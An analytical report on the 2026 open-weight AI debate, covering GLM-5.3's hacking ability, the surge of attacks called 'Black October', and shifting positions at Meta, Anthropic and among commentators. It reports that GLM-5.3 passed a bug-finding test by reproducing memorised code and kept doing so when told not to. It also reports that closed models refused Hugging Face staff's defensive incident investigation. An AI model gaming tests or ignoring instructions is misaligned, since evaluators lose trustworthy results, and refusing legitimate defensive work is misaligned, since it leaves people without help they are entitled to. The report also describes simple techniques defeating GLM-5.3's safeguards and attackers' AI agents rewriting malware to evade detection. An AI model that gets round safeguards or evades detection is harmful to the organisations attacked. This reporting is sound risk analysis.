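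According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that he had not taken part in talks with the administration about a ban. Both accounts can be true, because a company can seek restrictions short of a ban and Brockman spoke only for himself. Chinese developers also had commercial reasons for their position on openness. A director at Z.ai said in 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" to get people to use its models, which suggests that it might not always be necessary.

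### What became of the ban

The administration backed away after the outcry and focused on making American models more competitive, The Decoder reports. In early August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. It explicitly placed no restrictions on open models once developers had released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. If he is right, the administration based its decision more on a judgment about power than on a finding about risk.

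By mid-October the government had still not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). A few days later the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology and stop buying it. The order was dated 24 July, the same day as the open letter, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). It did not affect private use. China's commerce ministry nevertheless called it discriminatory and objected to recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

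In November the Commerce Department adopted a rule much closer to what Amodei had asked for. It blocked Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Americans could still download Chinese models, but the rule might delay new ones. Z.ai's next model, expected in November, might slip into 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's releases might grow from six months to a year or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026).

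## August–December 2026: GLM-5.3 as a test of the predictions

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at building cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of those abilities. The release of GLM-5.3's weights could test what people had predicted over the previous four months about how criminals would use such a model.

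The release came close to a natural experiment, an event that nobody designed as a test but that changes one disputed thing, so people can compare the world before and after. Earlier open-weight models had been too weak at hacking for this. But other things had also changed since April. Closed models had improved. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by researchers at Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), defenders in Project Glasswing had also used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The events that followed are therefore better evidence about GLM-5.3 in the autumn than about what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in the spring.

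### What people predicted

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collected several of the April predictions. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos" and expected attackers with the model to be able to exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software.

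Joshua Saxe supported releasing open weights, but he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that cybercriminals who ran capable models privately could direct teams of AI agents through every stage of an intrusion. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch and warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

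A July article in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argued that governments should prepare, mainly by improving their defences, for a world in which anyone could run a model of that class at their desk. Its prediction is about whether restrictions will work, not how much harm the models will do, so someone could agree with both Lawfare and Wiblin.

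The predictions were hard to check because hardly anyone said how many attacks would count as a disaster, what kind they would be, or how soon they would come.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai said it was delaying the release of the weights to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. The delay resembled the staged release that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends for models of intermediate risk.

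*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. People who downloaded the weights could bypass these safeguards, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how they used or modified the model.

The delay was probably more useful for fixing software. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But if people fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, they would fix only about 15% during the two-week delay, compared with about 80% in the nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

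According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. In Z.ai's tests, this raised the model's score from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew more than the designers had intended. Anyone with enough computing power and suitable training tasks could have tried the same thing with GLM-5.2. A safety test of an open-weight model on its release date may therefore greatly underestimate how capable people can make it within two months.

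### How close it came to Mythos Preview

By early September anyone could download GLM-5.3. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its report on 29 September. The table shows the main results from Anthropic, Z.ai and the security company Irregular.

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
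| Anthropic | Building complete exploits, in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Kimi K3: 32.2%; Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Irregular | Attacks with several dependent stages | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |

Blanco (2026) also reports the figures of 50 and 56 in *GLM-5.3*. If both models had 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of them and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. A simple calculation puts the confidence interval for the difference between about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour and about 6 points in Mythos Preview's, so chance could easily explain the gap.

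Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was a little further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's combined hacking index puts the model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models and slightly below Mythos Preview. Irregular saw a pattern of progress in GLM-5.3's multi-stage attacks that it had first observed in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

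The scores for finding flaws need more caution. Irregular planted bugs in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of code it had seen before. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. A model that remembers the original code may do worse on a company's private software. Closed models also relied on memory in Irregular's tests, so this casts more doubt on the scores than on the comparison between models.

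GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding is consistent with Irregular's result that GLM-5.3 refused none of its tasks.

These failure rates make little difference to a skilled criminal, who can download the weights and train the refusals away. They matter more for people who lack the skill or hardware to do that and use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company. The comparison between 50 and 56 exploits also leaves out that an ordinary criminal could download GLM-5.3 but could not get an account for Mythos Preview.

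GLM-5.3 was also probably much cheaper to run than Mythos Preview. It has 753 billion parameters and uses only 40 billion of them for each token, whereas Lambert had guessed that Mythos Preview had 8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 375 gigabytes of memory. Most home computers have less than that, but an organised gang could get hold of enough.

### "More or less fine"

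On 6 October Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would probably have been "more or less fine". He expected clearly more attacks, but thought this would have looked more like an acceleration than a sudden change in the level of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then.

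Lambert said the leading critics of open weights had in effect made the falsifiable prediction that current open models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm of a kind AI had not caused before. He thought the critics were "set up to be wrong".

A month without a known attack is evidence in his favour, but its strength depends on how likely people would have been to hear of one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that criminals are using GLM-5.3 for serious attacks. Let d be the chance that, if they are, investigators publicly trace at least one such attack to the model within the first month or so. If no report appears, the probability that criminals are using it this way falls to

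(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

The probability falls to about 17% if d is 80%, but only to about 47% if d is 10%, in which case the person has learned almost nothing. Victims often take weeks to notice an intrusion, and tracing it to a downloaded model is even harder, so d was probably low.

Like the predictions he criticised, Lambert's claim was hard to disprove. He had allowed for a clear increase in attacks, so it was unclear how large an increase would have proved him wrong.

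### Black October

Later that month, software developers and security researchers disclosed a rush of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. Reports of attacks also increased, and people began to call the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major security incident in the last days of October, although Lambert pointed out that thefts from such companies were common long before AI.

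The name covers both disclosures and attacks. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, usually made so that people can fix it, while an attack uses the flaw. If AI made defenders much better at finding bugs, disclosures would rise sharply even if criminals had no AI. But attackers also learn about flaws from disclosures before every organisation has fixed them, so a surge of defensive work can cause more attacks for a while.

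In their 25 October podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open weights and cybersecurity, and what would change their minds. In a partial written answer five days later, Lambert still largely stood by his earlier post but said he was "nervous about it" and stressed that he was not a security expert.

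He did withdraw the word "fine", at least for people who had not expected any turbulence. He wrote that the software industry would have to change how it worked, which would be expensive and difficult, and that he should have given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described this reasonably. He now considered Mowshowitz's forecast of chaos close to right. He thought the chaos had so far mainly affected companies that run large digital products, but he accepted that this could change.

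Lambert also clarified that his view was compatible with technology companies having to work much harder to protect people, but not with public infrastructure going down. This is a better test than "fine", although he didn't say how large a failure would count or how anyone would know that an open model had caused it.

### What investigators have traced to particular models

The best-documented attacks involve closed models, largely because their developers can see how people use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

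In one case, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage had planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine's government or to military drones. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until they no longer did. In another, criminals whom Anthropic suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one of these operations, attackers collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

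These cases support both sides of the dispute over weights. Criminals did serious damage with closed models weaker than Mythos Preview, so safeguards and monitoring had not kept them out. One attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. But Anthropic eventually noticed the operations, stopped them and warned others, which Z.ai could not do for someone running GLM-5.3 on their own computers. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't indicate how common such attacks are.

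The public record is much thinner for open-weight models. In August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The attackers may still have used a closed model, because "open-source agent" can refer to only the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, and such a program can run on a closed model.

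Epoch AI's work on patching gives clearer evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, though it isn't evidence of misuse. Epoch AI's researchers used the model to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert noted that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack, and that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the site. His point is fair, but criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades.

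Many attacks need no advanced AI. In *AI Didn’t Create The UK’s Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them*, the trade journalist Martin Hinton (2026) summarises the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misused accounts, flaws in public-facing applications, or remote access services. The NCSC had seen attackers use AI, but none of those uses had enabled a new class of attack. In recent incidents involving states, attackers had mostly exploited already known vulnerabilities.

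The NCSC classed 80 incidents as nationally significant, down from 204 the year before. The agency cautions that the numbers do not follow a simple trend, so the drop is weaker evidence against the alarm than it looks. The review's figures for its certification scheme run to August 2026. If its incident figures cover the same period, they end at about the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, which is too early to measure the model's effect.

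The review also describes the damage attackers could do before Mythos Preview existed. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, so another attack on that scale would not by itself show that open-weight models had made things worse.

In December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, testified before two subcommittees of the House of Representatives. Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, asked Congress for leadership to help Americans through "the coming storm". He illustrated the problem with three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage. The outage shows that investigators sometimes have to establish whether an attack occurred before asking who or what carried it out.

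### Why downloaded models are hard to trace

When someone uses a closed model to attack a company, the model's developer usually has a record of the requests, the account and the payment. Investigators can compare the times and targets in that record with what happened on the victim's computers. When the attacker runs a downloaded model, the corresponding record is on the attacker's own machine, and investigators may see it only if they seize the machine, the attacker makes a mistake, or the attacker used a hosting company that kept logs.

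Investigators may not learn much from the victim's computers either, because a recorded command looks the same whether a person, GLM-5.3 or Claude wrote it. Even with a full log of the July intrusion, Hugging Face could not at first identify the model responsible. Attackers can also fine-tune a downloaded model, which changes its behavior, or use several models in one operation. Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack is no longer a good clue to who is behind it, since individuals can now do what once took a skilled team.

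The difference in records can badly distort public evidence. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones, and developers and investigators identify the model in 30 of the first group but only 5 of the second. The public record would then contain six times as many attacks attributed to closed models, although criminals used both kinds equally often.

The many known cases of misuse of closed models therefore do not allow supporters of open weights to show that open models are safe. Critics, however, cannot assume that unidentified cases of open-model misuse exist, because if every unexplained attack counts as a probable attack with an open model, no evidence could ever count in favour of a release.

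### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | What had happened by the end of October 2026 | What remained undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: similar abilities would soon spread to less careful people | Anyone could download GLM-5.3 within five months | Whether the consequences would be severe |
| Wiblin: disaster if criminals or hostile states had the model | They could get one nearly as good, but Lambert saw no collapse of public infrastructure | Whether serious attacks were still undiscovered or yet to come |
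| Mowshowitz: a mass of unknown flaws, and chaos | Disclosures of critical flaws rose sharply | Whether attackers or defenders had gained more |
| Brockman: threats would accelerate | Reports of attacks rose | How many of the attacks involved open-weight models |
| Lambert: more attacks, but no sudden change in the level of risk | Broadly consistent with events so far | Whether October was the worst of it |

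Anthropic was right that such abilities would spread quickly, and Lawfare was right that one company's restrictions would not prevent it. The more alarming forecasts had not come true by the end of October, but two months was a short test. GLM-5.3 did not necessarily cause the surge in attacks, because closed models were also improving and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro by the time of Lambert's podcast.

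The NCSC's next annual review should cover most of GLM-5.3's first year as a public model, though incident counts alone will not show which models attackers used. Looking ahead to 2028, the agency thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. If essential services failed, such an attack would cross the line Lambert drew, but investigators would still have to find out whether the attackers had used an open-weight model and whether they could have done the same with a closed one.

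## Which positions changed, and for what reasons

Lambert withdrew the word "fine" after Black October but continued to support open weights. Other changes are harder to classify. A company can change its position on release, keep its position for new reasons, or compare its models with a different baseline. Dated statements help distinguish these changes, especially when someone said beforehand what would change their mind.

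### Meta since 2024

In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta had not committed to publishing every model, and would hold one back if there was "some qualitative change" in its abilities that made publishing irresponsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked for an example, Zuckerberg said it was hard to give one in the abstract, and that the answer depended on which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate.

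Patel objected that anyone can remove mitigations from open weights. Zuckerberg agreed this was a problem, but thought concentrated AI might be as dangerous as widespread AI. He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger model than everyone else. He expected widely available strong AI to protect software systems against attackers with weaker AI, but admitted he did not know whether the same was true of biological weapons.

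That July Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, arguing that open AI would be safer than the alternatives. He argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. He also wrote that publishing a model gave away no massive advantage (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). He said that publishing Meta's models did not undercut its revenue because the company did not depend on selling access to them (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

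A year later, on 30 July 2025, he sounded more cautious. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a memo he signed, predicted that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, so the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he denied that Meta's thinking had particularly changed. He said some models were becoming too big for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He also said superintelligence would bring different safety problems.

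His denial was partly fair, since he had not fully committed himself in April 2024. But the worry about helping competitors fits badly with the July 2024 essay. He cited no test result or incident, and his safety argument was a forecast about future models, so it is hard to say which observation, if any, influenced him.

Meta then withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. According to Fortune (2026), only selected partners could connect their software to the model, through a private preview, which made it even less available than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

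*Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, and announced that it would also open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August, Zuckerberg wrote that the company could resume open releases because its new AI laboratory was "up and running". This reason concerns the company's organisation and has no bearing on risk.

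Most of the essay is about power. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same of hacking, because widely available AI would help people secure every system. The comparison is much weaker for biology, where the victim of a new virus has no equivalent of a lawyer to defend them. Zuckerberg says that biological risk calls for extra humility because it has few precedents. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve treatments faster.

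He also says he would change his approach to biology "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That is a real condition, but for open weights it would be met too late. The newsletter Platformer complained more broadly that the essay turned AI safety into a question of who holds power and neglected whether anyone can control the systems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar point to Fortune (2026). AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies.

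In early September Meta had not decided whether to open its newer Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). About a week later Zuckerberg told another podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, its best model, with closed weights. Three days later it published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that because of "both safety and capabilities" Meta would generally not open its most powerful models.

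*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's September remark as close to the opposite of Wang's policy. The two are compatible if "releasing" a model includes offering it as a service. But people who use Muse Wonder as a service depend on Meta, which can withdraw it, so the closed launch does less than an open one would for the balance of power that Zuckerberg says he wants.

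Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the 816-billion-parameter model had extra safety training and met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework, but it does not say what result would have stopped the release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added. He places it above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both of which anyone could already download. An attacker who had those models would therefore have gained little from Meta's. This is a good argument for opening this model and keeping Muse Wonder closed, although it relies on the moving baseline of models already available.

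So Meta changed its position on releasing its best models, while Zuckerberg's stated fear of concentrated power stayed much the same. The change also coincided with Meta's commercial interests. Its shares rose 6% on the day it launched the closed Muse Spark. According to Nolan, Meta was trying to regain momentum against OpenAI and Anthropic and to reassure investors when it returned to open releases in August. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires any company that deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement. Because commercial interests could also explain Meta's decisions, outsiders cannot infer from those decisions how much the safety argument counted.

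In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he should not be the only person deciding on releases, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each model met them. If Meta publishes those criteria before it trains a model, outsiders could check whether a result changed its decision about release.

### Anthropic's record before July 2026

In his July reply to the open letter, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and had held the same main positions for years. The company's earlier statements mostly support him. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Amodei was fairly relaxed about small open models but worried about the direction larger ones were taking. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The Case for Targeted Regulation* argued that rules should depend on measured risks and should neither favour nor disfavour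 open weights as such. After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei called the availability of its weights a red herring, and later in 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark asked Congress for the power to test all leading models, open or closed.

Anthropic's position on open weights was therefore conditional throughout, but its requests to governments changed more. In July 2024 it asked California's lawmakers to remove the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state penalise developers before any harm occurred. Two years later it wanted governments to require tests of every sufficiently capable model before release. Models had become far more capable in between, which could justify the change, but Amodei presented his policy as a continuation.

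He had also become slightly more hopeful about China. In early 2025 he doubted that an agreement between the two countries would work. In July 2026 he wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so was in its own interest. That would be a narrower agreement than a general slowdown, so the two views are compatible.

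Anthropic's position has also been commercially convenient, since its proposals would hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei did at least name the kind of evidence that should decide whether to release open weights. If pre-release tests found that an open model posed no greater danger, he would have no stated reason to oppose its release. But he gave no threshold, so two people could disagree about whether the same test results should satisfy him.

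### Researchers and commentators

Yoshua Bengio had supported open-source research for most of his career, but by July 2023 he wanted to keep the small minority of dangerous systems out of public hands. He changed his position because rapid progress had made human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, seem possible within two decades. The first uplift experiments came out only after this, so they cannot have caused the change.

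His later work is consistent with that view. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and in 2026 co-wrote Casper's paper on the open problems of open-weight models, and someone who objects only to the most dangerous releases can do both without changing position.

Yann LeCun saw much the same progress and still supported openness. In 2023 he was Meta's chief AI scientist, so this position suited his employer. He left at the end of 2025, a few months before Meta made Muse Spark a closed model. In early 2026, in the Interconnects podcast episode *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, the policy analyst Dean Ball said that LeCun considered it inevitable that a global consortium would build open AI, because the technology was too important for one country to own. If this second-hand account is accurate, LeCun's support for openness outlasted both his job at Meta and the company's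 own policy of openness, which makes it less likely that he was simply defending the company.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, continued to oppose open weights. In 2024 he wrote repeatedly that they were unsafe and that nothing could fix this. He was relieved in 2025 that gpt-oss was no larger, which suggests that he did not regard every open model as equally bad. By Lambert's own account, the events of autumn 2026 came close to the chaos Mowshowitz had forecast, so they gave him no reason to soften his position. But they do not confirm his whole case, because he also worries about people losing control of AI, and a month of software vulnerabilities is weak evidence about that.

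Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has feared both uncontrolled AI and the concentration of power that trying to control it might bring. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better vaccines and more secure software. By January 2025, in *d/acc: one year later*, he took seriously the possibility that very powerful AI was only a few years away. He preferred to start with legal liability, but suggested being ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if liability was not enough.

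Buterin greatly changed how far he would go to slow AI down, but he did not change his position on open weights. His emergency measure targeted industrial-scale hardware, so people could still have run small downloaded models at home. Evidence about timing led him to a different remedy, and his concern about power helps explain why that remedy was not a ban on publishing weights.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, helped write the marginal-risk framework. In early 2024 their main complaint was that critics of open models had not shown how much harm those models added. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they relied more on a second argument, that limits on the spread of AI would be very hard to enforce and that depending on them would leave society fragile if they failed. They preferred to strengthen defences that would work no matter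 who had the models.

They had not changed their verdict, but their newer argument depends less on uplift trials. Even a trial that found a large uplift would not show that restrictions could be enforced, and it might make better defences look more urgent. Their original framework is easier to test. GLM-5.3 cast doubt on the assumptions behind the framework's 2024 conclusion about hacking, so anyone who still cites that conclusion should work through the framework's six steps again.

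### The changes compared

| Who | Earlier and later view | What changed | Reason given | Condition named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Publish leading models (2024); publish weaker ones and keep the best closed (2026) | Verdict on its best models | Safety and capabilities | A "qualitative change", undefined; for biology, harmful examples |
| Anthropic | Danger depends on the model (2023–2026) | Policy, from opposing penalties before harm to wanting mandatory tests | Presented as a continuation | Test results, with no threshold |
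| Bengio | Supported open source; since 2023, would withhold the most dangerous systems | Verdict on those systems | Human-level AI might come much sooner | Dangerous capabilities, with no specific test |
| LeCun | Supports openness (2023 and 2026) | Who he expects to build open AI | Too important for one country to own | None in these statements |
| Mowshowitz | Open weights are unsafe (2024 and 2026) | Little | Events partly fitted his forecast | None in these statements |
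| Buterin | Speed up defence (2023); also prepare to limit computing power (2025) | Remedy | Powerful AI might be close | Liability rules proving insufficient |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Oppose broad restrictions (2024 and 2025) | Main reason | Restrictions are hard to enforce and make society fragile | The stated assumptions of their framework |
| OpenAI | Withheld GPT-2 at first (2019); published gpt-oss (2025) | Verdict on models below its best, and the baseline | Tests below its danger threshold, and little added to existing open models | "High" capability, judged internally |
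| Z.ai | Published GLM-5.2; delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks (2026) | Procedure | Time for safety tests and controls | "Red lines", applied by judgment |
| Lambert | Supports open weights (2025 and 2026) | How much disruption he expects | The surge in vulnerabilities and attacks | Failure of public infrastructure |
| US government | Monitor the risks (2024); promote American open models (2025 and 2026) | Reasons | Competition with China | Thresholds proposed in 2024 but never set |

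Bengio, Meta and OpenAI each changed their positions on releasing the weights of some class of model, and Scott Alexander moved from opposing openness in 2015 to neutrality in 2026. None of them changed position because of an uplift trial. Tests of marginal risk have influenced how developers release a model more than whether they want to release one.

OpenAI's and Meta's new conclusions also served their commercial interests. Among the companies in the table, Z.ai comes closest to being an exception, but its two-week delay did it little harm.

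The conditions in the last column also differ in usefulness, because developers can test for only some of them before releasing a model. OpenAI can check whether a model has reached High capability, and a developer could test for Ryan Greenblatt's condition, that a model could substantially speed up AI research. Zuckerberg's harmful examples and Lambert's failing infrastructure would appear only after a release.

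### Good reasons for staying put

People can be right to keep their position after new evidence if the evidence concerns a harm their position doesn't depend on. In the biology trials, novices with AI did no better in a laboratory. That gave a campaigner against fake sexual images no reason to worry less, and it gave Holly Elmore, who fears losing control of AI, little reason to. Similarly, someone who defends open weights as a form of publishing did not have to reconsider when GLM-5.3 turned out to be good at hacking.

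Someone who treats every event as support for their position is harder to judge. After a break-in at Hugging Face, staff investigated with an open model after closed ones had refused. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng called this a clear example of open models making defence easier, which it was. He also concluded that openness makes technology safer in general, but one successful defence cannot show how much open models help attackers. He did not say what kind of incident would count against his view.

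A reason is less likely to be an excuse if the person held it before the evidence arrived, as Ball did. He said in early 2026 that he had gone into AI policy because he expected governments to want control over a technology that citizens would need for their freedom. He called open weights the "insurance policy". He was hardly a partisan of openness, since he also had concerns about open models, expected the best closed ones to pull further ahead, and was working for OpenAI by July.

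The US Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk strengthened his view. He thought it would make foreign governments, and perhaps American companies, more afraid of relying on a model that Washington could take away. Lambert, who was interviewing him, said he felt the need to build open models more than ever. Both men had learned something new about this danger, but not about marginal risk.
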